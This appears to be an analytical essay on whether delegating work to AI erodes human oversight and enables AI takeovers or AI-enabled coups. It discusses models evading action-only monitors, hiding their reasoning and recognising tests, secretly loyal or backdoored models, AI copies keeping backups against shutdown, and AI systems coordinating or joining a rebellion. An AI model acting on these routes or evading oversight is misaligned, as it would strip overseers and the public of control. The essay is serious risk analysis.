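METR lists two outside tests of such monitoring in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Each took three weeks and found vulnerabilities that were new to the testers. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR had not verified this. The tests are evidence that the monitoring has weaknesses, but they also let a company find weaknesses before an agent exploits them.

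Monitoring may become less effective even where it stays in use. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a monitor a chance to spot bad intentions early. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. In simulated tests where researchers told models to escape from weak confinement, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The Institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

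The models were following instructions in those tests, so the results measure what they can do, not what they would choose to do. The results also complicate the third premise, according to which delegation causes the loss of oversight, because a more capable model would be harder to monitor even if a company gave it no more work than before. The two causes occur together, since companies delegate most to the most capable models, but they need different remedies. A company could reverse the effect of the volume of delegated work by delegating less or by proving more of its code correct. To reverse the effect of capability, it would have to find better ways to monitor its models or go back to weaker ones.

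People's ability to stop AI development has held up better than their ability to see what AI systems are doing. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving agents in 2026. In both cases, people had already noticed that something was wrong.

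## Replacing soldiers and officials who could refuse orders

Engineers at AI companies may lack the time to read most of what their agents write, but they can still switch the agents off. Soldiers and officials have a similar power over anyone who tries to seize a state. They can refuse orders, and plotters need people to control the streets, pay the troops and run the ministries. Soldiers and officials would lose this power if AI took over their jobs and obeyed orders they would have refused.

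### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They note that even dictators depend on other people, any of whom might refuse to help. AI that could do everyone's job would end that dependence. A coup could then succeed with very few human supporters, even in a democracy with no history of coups. The most likely leaders would be heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI companies.

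The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. Forethought names three things that would make coups easier.

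A workforce of AI systems could be loyal to a single leader. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask that military robots obey him. Suppose a rival country is arming quickly, and engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an unlawful order that soldiers would have refused, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

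AI systems could also have secret loyalties. If the head of an AI company had replaced his engineers with obedient AI agents, he could tell the agents to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help build its successor, and the army might eventually buy a descendant that had been prepared for years to pass the army's tests. In 2025, researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but the deception was crude, and doing this to a well-known model would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. Automating AI research removes those colleagues, though Anthropic estimated that people still led about three quarters of its research in August 2026, which left many potential witnesses.

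The remaining danger is that a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Rising costs or a government-led merger could reduce the number of leading developers, and executives could demand unrestricted access to models that their own staff are not allowed to use. Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The gap was short because Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards. Many organisations had access in the meantime, which is much safer than one person having it, but a private company chose them.

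An executive with the best AI could make AI systems secretly loyal to himself in a way that auditors with weaker AI could not detect. But those systems might be misaligned and only pretending to be loyal, in which case his coup could succeed and then turn into an AI takeover.

### From loyal machines to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Military robots might obey a leader who orders them to surround parliament, or they might secretly answer to someone outside the chain of command. An attacker might hack them, disabling some and using the others. Or the head of a company with advanced factories might secretly build a robot army. Only the secret army would work against a state whose own forces were still human. In the other cases, the plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other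 units stayed out of the way.

AI could also help with more familiar methods. An elected leader might use it to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and replace officials who objected. This would be executive aggrandisement with far fewer people to slow it down. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all at once that the coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. The message serves the same purpose as Singh's radio broadcast but is more persuasive, because each officer hears it from a source he consults every day.

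In April 2025, Forethought thought that all three dangers depended on AI "much more advanced" than existed then. By late 2026 some of the steps look much closer than others:

| Route | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot forces obey one leader | Machines that can replace soldiers, in large numbers | Well beyond what armies are known to have |
| Robot forces have a secret loyalty | The same machines, and a loyalty that survives testing | Well beyond what armies are known to have |
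| An attacker hacks robot forces | The same machines, and a big lead in hacking | Hacking has advanced quickly, but the machines are missing |
| A secret private army | AI that designs and builds weapons almost without people | The most distant |
| A leader replaces officials with loyal AI | AI that does most office work reliably | Possible for some jobs |
| False advice to officers | An adviser that most officers trust, and control of it | Possible if officers come to rely on one |

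Routes to takeover that need robot soldiers would weaken resistance the most, but they are also the most speculative. Forethought's case for them rests on invented scenarios and the expectation that military competition will overcome generals' caution. Routes through offices and advisers need much less advanced technology, but they leave in place human soldiers who could still refuse orders.

### What armies and governments have delegated

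As far as the public record shows, by late 2026 governments had mostly used AI to help soldiers and officials, not to replace them. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 for work connected with military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

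The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Forethought wrote in 2025 that military AI was built only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. Under that arrangement, operators can still refuse orders.

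Automation may reduce the number of people who could refuse orders, even if no weapon becomes fully autonomous. An operator who directs a hundred drones can refuse just as a pilot can, but a plotter has to win over only that operator instead of a hundred pilots.

The US government's 2024 inventory lists more than 1,700 uses of AI outside the Defense Department, but it counts systems, so it doesn't show how many payments, arrests or licences still need a person's agreement. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a US official who told the *Washington Post* in February 2025 that "the end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines". It also cites the British prime minister's plan for AI to take over some of civil servants' work.

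This only partly supports the third premise. Militaries have delegated some operational tasks to AI, but there is little public evidence that this has removed many people who could have refused an unlawful order.

### Ten officials and ten copies

Suppose a leader needs ten officials to carry out an unlawful order, and each has a 50% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

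Suppose a leader's order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each of whom would independently obey half of such orders. All ten would obey about one order in 1,000. Now suppose that ten copies of one AI model replace them, and the model would also obey half of such orders. Copies that receive the same order in the same circumstances make the same decision, so all ten would obey half the time. The leader would be about 500 times as likely to get his way, even though each copy is no more obedient than the official it replaced.

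Real copies would not match perfectly, because models' answers vary somewhat and each copy would see a different part of the operation. Officials aren't independent either. One way to represent partial correlation is to say that a shared cause settles all ten decisions at once with probability c, and that otherwise each official decides alone:

Chance that all obey = c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 1/1,024

If c is 0.1, the chance is about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times higher than for independent officials. Even if c is 0.01, it is about six times higher.

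The answer also depends on how the shared influence works. It might make all ten officials somewhat more willing on some days and less willing on others, rather than determining all their decisions on rare occasions. The right-hand column below assumes that their shared willingness follows a beta distribution, a standard way to model an uncertain probability.

| Correlation between any two officials | All obey, if a shared cause settles everything | All obey, if shared willingness varies |
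|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Human officials may belong well down this table, because they influence one another's decisions. Officers in a coup try to do what other officers are doing, and nearly all of Noske's senior officers declined to defend Berlin in 1920. If the correlation between officials is 0.2 and comes from a shared cause, replacing them with identical copies raises the danger about fivefold, from 10 to 50 per cent. That is still a large increase, but much smaller than the 500-fold figure, which assumes that officials decide independently. That has probably never been true of any civil service.

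The risk also depends on how many of the ten the leader needs. If he needs six, independent officials give him what he wants 38 per cent of the time, not far below the copies' 50 per cent. If he needs only one, for example to hand over the codes to an armoury, he would find a willing official among ten independent ones 99.9 per cent of the time, so the copies, still at 50 per cent, would be much safer. Identical copies are most dangerous when an attempt needs many people to cooperate, as most coups do.

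The calculation so far has assumed that the model is as willing as each official to obey an unlawful order. A model that obeyed only one such order in a thousand would be about as safe as the ten independent officials, even if every copy acted alike. But a plotter could reword the order and try again. If each new wording had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, about 700 attempts would give the plotter an even chance of success. A human official who was asked that many times would presumably tell somebody. Forethought proposes that AI systems should likewise alert independent outsiders when anyone asks for help with a coup. This would do little to stop a plotter who could test different wordings on a private copy.

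### Building AI that refuses

Engineers could also try to build refusal into AI. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever it expects its master to get away with it.

AI henchmen would be more dangerous than corrupt officials because the threat of prison or a lawsuit deters officials but would not deter an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for rudeness by forging a doctor's note to deny him medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law does not treat it as a person. The medical staff would have acted on the forged note in good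 faith, and in some states the prisoner could not sue the state either.

They suggest keeping AI henchmen out of sensitive government jobs from the start, much as the law bars some convicted criminals from the FBI and the armed forces. In a related article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

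If this worked, AI could refuse more reliably than people. The captain near the presidential palace joined a coup he disliked because he was afraid of ending up on the losing side. A model with no career or family to protect would lack that motive. In the captain's formula, as the penalty for losing approaches zero, the chance of success he would require before joining rises above 100 per cent, so no broadcast could persuade him. Correlation between copies of the model would then help the defenders, because every copy would refuse. Engineers could also test the model in ten thousand simulated coups before deploying it, which is impossible with a human officer.

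O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training gives no strong guarantee that a model will follow the law. A model that perfectly followed its user's intentions wouldn't solve the problem, because it would help a user who intended to break the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the proposal's legal basis and technical limits. Simulated coups would be weaker evidence of how a model would really behave if it recognised them as tests, which recent models often seem to do.

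The law also permits some of the steps leaders take to escape control. Orbán's party changed Hungary's constitution lawfully, and a ministry that followed the law would have carried out the changes. Forethought points out that planting a secret loyalty in a model may not be illegal either, so developers would need separate rules against it.

A government could avoid relying on any one model by buying from several suppliers. Forethought recommends this for military AI, and adds that the suppliers must not all use the same developer's AI to design their products. But variety protects people only if nobody can reassign the work quickly. Suppose a coup needs the systems of five suppliers, and each system has an independent 50 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all five obey is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. If the leader can give all the work to any system that obeys, he needs only one,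 and his chance rises to about 97 per cent.

The most direct safeguard is to keep people in these jobs. One Forethought proposal would let senior officers command large groups of autonomous weapons only through human subordinates. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments will keep AI out of such work altogether. AI could improve public services, officials may need it to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals may adopt it anyway. But governments could use AI for these reasons without removing every person who can refuse an order.

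### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over a model's refusals began when Anthropic would not relax its contract with the US military. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the contract barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

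On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared Anthropic a risk to the supply chain. They told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that Hegseth's department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, but instead used a rarely invoked security law.

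The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked the wider bans. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the official record behind the measures as "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was itself a security risk. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,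 which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

The government has a serious argument that an unelected company has power over an army if it can make the army's software stop working. Forethought counts the heads of AI companies among the most likely plotters, so it would also worry about a supplier with that much control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of technology that the army depends on.

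However, the ability that troubled the court could also stop a coup. When soldiers refuse to storm a parliament, a military operation fails too. A commander can't easily tell in advance whether a model's restrictions will block a legitimate operation or an illegal one, and has good reason to see either outcome as a defect in the product.

The dispute also weakens Forethought's expectation that contract terms would be a durable safeguard because a government can't rewrite them alone. The Pentagon avoided the terms by dropping Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to sell models with fewer restrictions. Excluding a supplier also leaves the military with fewer different models, which makes correlated failure more likely. But Judge Lin's ruling strengthens contract terms as a safeguard, since a company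 that can win in court has less to fear from retaliation.

None of this shows that the government wanted AI that would obey unlawful orders. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if its sensitive systems include them, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A law-following model might have suited the Pentagon better than Claude, because it would enforce the law rather than the company's own limits. O'Keefe and colleagues think enforcing the law is more legitimate, since legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them, whereas a developer's staff are a small and unrepresentative group. The Pentagon and the developer would still have to agree on what the law allowed.

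### Who decides when a model should refuse

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct intended to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at any task it can finish only by working around its rules. Microsoft asked the public to comment on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

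These rules are meant to constrain AI systems that act against everyone's wishes, and they should make an AI takeover harder. They help less against an AI-enabled coup, in which a human uses AI to seize power. For example, a president who ordered a model to cut off parliament's telephones could say that he was exercising human control.

A model could refuse the order to cut the telephones and still let the president switch it off. This is roughly what a conscientious official does when he refuses an order and is dismissed, and it gives the model no licence to fight its operators. But Kapp could not find new staff for the Reichsbank in five days, whereas a president might replace a refusing model with a more obedient one in minutes. A refusal would delay him only if he needed somebody else's agreement to install the replacement.

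Someone also has to decide in advance which orders the model should refuse. If the supplier decides, a private company can veto the government's orders. The appeals court's majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance the risks of using Claude, but in a self-coup the model would need to refuse the president's own orders. The court was ruling on a purchase, however, and nothing in the reported decision would prevent Congress from requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders.

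Even a good law would leave hard cases. Forethought considers several ways for a model to handle them and finds a danger in each. A model could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but that person might have hidden intentions. It could defer to a committee, as officials defer to courts, but a committee that every machine obeyed could seize power itself. If the model relied on its own reading of the text, a plotter with good lawyers, or good AI, might find a loophole. Forethought advises testing rules and models against as many strange cases as possible before anyone depends on them.

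In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, which he can lawfully do in some circumstances, and sent soldiers to parliament. The soldiers had a couple of hours to decide how far to obey him. The Constitutional Court took four months to reach its judgment. A law-following model in the soldiers' place would have had to interpret the constitution itself that night.

A model might instead stand aside whenever the law is unclear and leave the matter to human soldiers, an option that O'Keefe and colleagues quote from *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025. But standing aside can help either side. The soldiers' passivity in Seoul helped parliament, while in Berlin in 1920 the army's passivity helped Kapp, and civilians had to defeat him. If the state had given those civilians' jobs to models that also stood aside, nobody would have been left to stop him.

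## Whether a takeover would need a weakened society

Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany failed partly because the people who ran the country's trains, banks and power stations refused to cooperate, and he could not govern without them. The fourth premise is that an AI takeover would have to overcome the same kind of resistance. Some of the best-known writers on AI risk disagree because they expect a sufficiently capable AI system to defeat even a society at full strength. If they are right, it would hardly matter whether society had weakened beforehand.

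### An opponent that would win anyway

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* discusses whether AI could give one superpower such an advantage over the others. Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, uses the term for AI systems that could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Once such a system exists, people are safe only if it chooses not to try.

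Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a system could take over in ways that avoid human resistance almost entirely. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and pays somebody to mix the ingredients, or one that breaks into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. Neither plan requires an officer to obey an order. The person mixing the ingredients could refuse, but wouldn't know what they were for, much like the clerks who would have signed for a routine fuel purchase.

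Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they consider human extinction the predictable result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. They want a worldwide halt and think other policies, presumably including keeping more human auditors, are basically irrelevant.

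A reader of Carlsmith's post compared this view to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. You can be almost certain that he will beat you without being able to predict how. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants a detailed plan before worrying about a takeover. But chess players start with the same pieces. Carlsen would probably lose to a decent club player if he had to start without his queen and rooks. An AI system on a rented computer starts with far less than a government has, and nobody knows how much extra intelligence would make up for that.

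Bostrom's examples also depend on a takeover being easy. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* cites one in which an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that it has succeeded. This makes sense if a takeover involves almost no effort or risk. If the attempt might fail, the AI would be risking the paperclip it already had to be slightly more certain that it had made one.

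### Opponents that are only somewhat stronger

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) gives the best statement of the opposing view, though he also takes the danger seriously. He argues that the outcome depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the AI's own abilities. An AI system could outperform the best individual experts and still lose to a large organisation with good technology, including AI it can trust. Governments, banks and data centres would be watching for trouble. The system might also need laboratories or factories, which are hard to hide.

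How much an AI could achieve by hacking depends on the defences at the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. But nobody was defending the network during the attacks. The test therefore shows that the models can break into a fairly secure system, but not how much active defenders would have hindered them.

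Carlsmith also lists ways an AI system could weaken society by itself, such as spreading mistrust or compromising banks and law enforcement. So even if a takeover needed a weakened society, it might not need years of delegation first. Delegation would still make weakening society easier if it gave the system access to such institutions.

Even if overwhelmingly powerful systems eventually arrive, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that people could first use weaker ones to improve alignment research, cybersecurity and perhaps cooperation between governments. These systems would have to do the work properly, which they may be more likely to do while a takeover attempt would probably fail. A society's resistance to takeover might therefore help people prepare for a superintelligence even if it could never stop one.

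### How fast capability grows and how much an AI can use

Much of this disagreement is about how long the world will have AI systems that are dangerous but beatable. In the toy model, an attacker's strength has to grow 81-fold for its chance of success to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. That takes a little over six years if its strength doubles every year, or a little over six weeks if it doubles every week. If a country loses half its ability to resist, the attacker reaches any given chance of success one doubling sooner. That loss matters much more when a doubling takes a year than when it takes a week.

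This assumes that the defenders' strength doesn't grow. If they also use AI, and their strength grows by half every year while the attacker's doubles, the same change takes about 15 years. So the attacker's lead matters as well as the overall speed. Carlsmith distinguishes a fast take-off, in which AI improves very quickly, from a concentrated one, in which one group or AI system ends up with much more powerful AI than anyone else. AI could improve quickly everywhere without changing the balance of power much. He thinks serious risks could arise even if take-off is neither fast nor concentrated, because many AI systems could seek power over a longer period.

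The two sides also seem to disagree about how much of its ability an AI system could use immediately. A system might design a new weapon in an afternoon but then need months of experiments to make it work. Running more copies of itself would take more computing power, which it would have to buy, rent or steal. Carlsmith expects constraints like these to slow some takeover attempts and make them easier to detect. In Yudkowsky's examples, the AI avoids most of these constraints by hiring someone to do the physical work or using computers that already exist.

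Recent evidence doesn't settle whether a takeover would need a weakened society. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This shows that progress can speed up, but a doubling is much slower than an explosion over a few weeks. It is also unclear how much an AI's higher scores on well-specified tasks would help it in a conflict with a government.

### The conquistadors as precedents

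Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. His evidence is three small European forces that quickly conquered large territories in the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The city's inhabitants then rose against him and drove him out with heavy losses, but he returned in 1521 and captured the city.

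Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him, then killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital.

Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies who had more cannons than he did.

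Kokotajlo attributes these successes to better technology combined with more experience of conquest and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI with a modest lead might do something similar, perhaps without robots. In one version, people with AI advisers fight people without them, and by the time the side with advisers wins, the advisers are really in charge.

The conquistadors relied heavily on local allies, which complicates the idea that a tiny force conquered an empire. In the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented the Aztecs, so the conquest was as much a rebellion as a foreign invasion. In *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, Gardiner treats defection as central to the empire's story and warns that Spanish accounts presented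 the conquest as a just war. The Spaniards who wrote those accounts also had reason to exaggerate their own role.

Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan after its people had driven Cortés out, and it killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, before the Spanish came back. By the time Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. After critics raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped this caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

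His best reason for dropping the requirement of a weakened society is that Afonso succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Afonso wanted ports, and a fleet can capture a port without defeating the empire behind it. He also exploited local conflicts, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

The conquistadors had some serious failures, although Kokotajlo says they did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes" and denies that he picked only the successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Florida had no emperor he could capture and no empire whose subjects wanted to overthrow it. That may partly explain why he did so much worse than Cortés, although he was also a poor commander.

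These cases partly support the fourth premise, because the conquerors did best where their opponents were already divided. But the Aztecs were vulnerable because many of their subjects wanted to end their rule, not because they had lost their expertise or handed their army's work to the Spanish. An AI system could exploit similar resentment even in a country with excellent officials and generals, and keeping experts in their jobs would do little to prevent that.

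### How AI systems differ from human plotters

Like a colonel who may face a firing squad if his coup fails, an AI system could have something to lose from a failed takeover, because its developers might shut it down or retrain it before it got what it wanted. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that the system would also consider what it could get by behaving well. If failure would leave it with nothing, a system that could get 80 per cent of what it wanted by cooperating would need a better than 80 per cent chance of success to make a takeover worth attempting, so strong resistance should deter it. A system with little to gain from cooperating, like the one in the toy model that expected its developers to replace it, might try even with a very small chance of success.

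Most colonels want to stay alive and out of prison, whatever their politics, but an AI system might not have an equivalent reason to be cautious. This weakens the analogy with coups, especially for systems whose aims are very different from ours.

The need for allies strengthens the analogy, though the allies may not be human. Carlsmith points out that nobody alive could take over the world without other people's cooperation. An AI system might also need people, whom it could pay, deceive or threaten, but it would need fewer if it could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons. Delegation could help it most directly by putting machines in jobs where people could have refused to cooperate.

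A takeover might also need other AI systems. Carlsmith expects that people will probably come to rely on some powerful AI systems to restrain others. If the restraining systems could coordinate, they might be able to take over together. They might not need to plan it. If one system openly rebelled, others might join because they expected it to win and wanted a share of the power, or because they feared that its defeat would leave them worse off. Singh gives a very similar account of coups, in which officers join whichever side they expect to win. People trying to stop a takeover would then have to convince the other AI systems that the rebel was losing.

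Copying weakens the analogy the most. Human plotters have to recruit, and any recruit may betray them. If each of 100 conspirators independently has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that the plot stays secret is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An AI system that ran 100 copies of itself would avoid much of this risk if the copies shared its goals. They might not, since two copies that each cared only about their own survival could be rivals. Someone might also notice unexplained activity on 100 computers. But a system that relied only on loyal copies would not have to worry about disobedience, as the Moscow plotters did with their commandos in 1991. It would also be harder to arrest than human plotters. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backups that people could not remove them all without something as drastic as shutting down the internet.

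Those copies would still need electricity and chips, which makes an AI system more like an ordinary plotter. The strike against Kapp cut off most of Berlin's electricity. A similar strike today would stop a data centre once its backup generators ran out of fuel. Replacing worn-out chips would also be difficult, because a chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes a long time to build. As long as people run the power stations and factories, an AI system that seized power openly would have to win or force their cooperation.

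However, cutting the power would also hurt hospitals and homes, so the strikers might give up first. Existing chips could last for years, which might be long enough for the system to automate the work. A system that stayed hidden could use computers whose owners thought they were serving an ordinary customer. The dependence on people therefore protects much better against an open takeover than against a secret one, and it shrinks as power stations and factories need fewer workers.

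The analogy with coups is also weaker because an AI system might get more attempts than human plotters do. A government that defeats a coup can usually jail the people behind it. Talat Aydemir, the Turkish colonel who backed down in 1962, did make a second attempt in 1963, but the government hanged him the next year. An AI system might survive a failed attempt because it had copies elsewhere. Even if it didn't, developers who kept their training methods might produce another system with similar aims. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be about 65 per cent.

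But attempts wouldn't be independent if people learned from them. Carlsmith expects that serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. The time between attempts would matter too. In an example from his post on "first critical tries", an AI system escapes from its developer and starts copying itself in one country, and another system later does the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are days apart, people may have to fight both at once.

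Yudkowsky's main worry is that people won't get a second chance. His phrase "first critical try" refers to the first time people run an AI system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they couldn't learn from failing on that try. One reader of Carlsmith's post replied that neither people nor the AI can reliably tell in advance which try is the critical one. The AI might attempt a takeover too early and lose, or wait when it could have won. In the second case, people could wrongly conclude that they had passed the critical try and keep using the same system.

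## Whether the loss would be noticed and reversed

An AI system that waits for better odds of taking over also gives people time to restore the oversight they have lost. The argument's last premise is that they wouldn't restore it in time, because nobody would notice the loss or because reversing it would require giving up too much. But people have often noticed what a new technology was doing to them and resisted it.

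### The missing backlash

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, draws on that history in *Why do we need social singularity?* to criticise the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He finds that all of the many feedback loops in these scenarios make things worse. Neither scenario includes feedback that works like a thermostat, where a trend provokes more opposition the further it goes. He attributes this gap to technological determinism, the habit of treating technology as the cause of change and society as adapting to it.

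Jedlička thinks the opposition would begin with how people interpret AI, whatever its real effects. If enough customers believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to escape human control could lead people to restrict it before it does. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in society's behaviour caused by the expectation of a technological singularity.

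People also organise against technology that threatens their work. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines their opponents organising too, with a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose incomes depend on AI facing a resistance movement of people who have lost out because of it. He thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because the outcome would differ between Europe, China and the United States.

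This is a good objection to any scenario in which billions of people lose their influence without a fight. It is weaker against the argument from coups, because a takeover could happen while the loss was still reversible. Jedlička grants that AI takeover attempts could happen regardless of the state of public debate.

His examples also show that resistance is common, but not that it succeeds. He says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Even a serious conflict over AI might help an attacker, as the Aztecs' quarrels with their subjects helped Cortés.

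Public protests may focus on lost jobs and do little to protect oversight. A weaver could see the loom that had taken his work. But when an auditor stops reading an AI system's records, nobody loses wages and the auditor's job gets easier, so people may have little reason to protest.

### Why people might not turn back

People might see the danger and still keep delegating, because whoever stops would lose ground to competitors. Suppose two companies can each pay engineers to check their AI systems' work or leave the checking to AI. If both pay engineers, each makes a profit of 8. If only one does, it makes 3 and its rival makes 10. If neither does, each makes 5. Each company earns more by leaving the checking to AI, whatever its rival does, but both would earn more if both paid engineers than if neither did.

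A fine of 3 for dropping the engineers would make keeping them more profitable, whatever the rival did. If the rival kept its engineers, a company would make 7 by dropping its own and 8 by keeping them. If the rival dropped them, the company would make 2 by doing the same and 3 by keeping its own. Competition therefore makes it difficult for companies to restore oversight voluntarily, but a rule that binds all of them can overcome this difficulty. Such a rule needs a government willing to impose it, and often agreement between governments.

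In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* warns that the industry's incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

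Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

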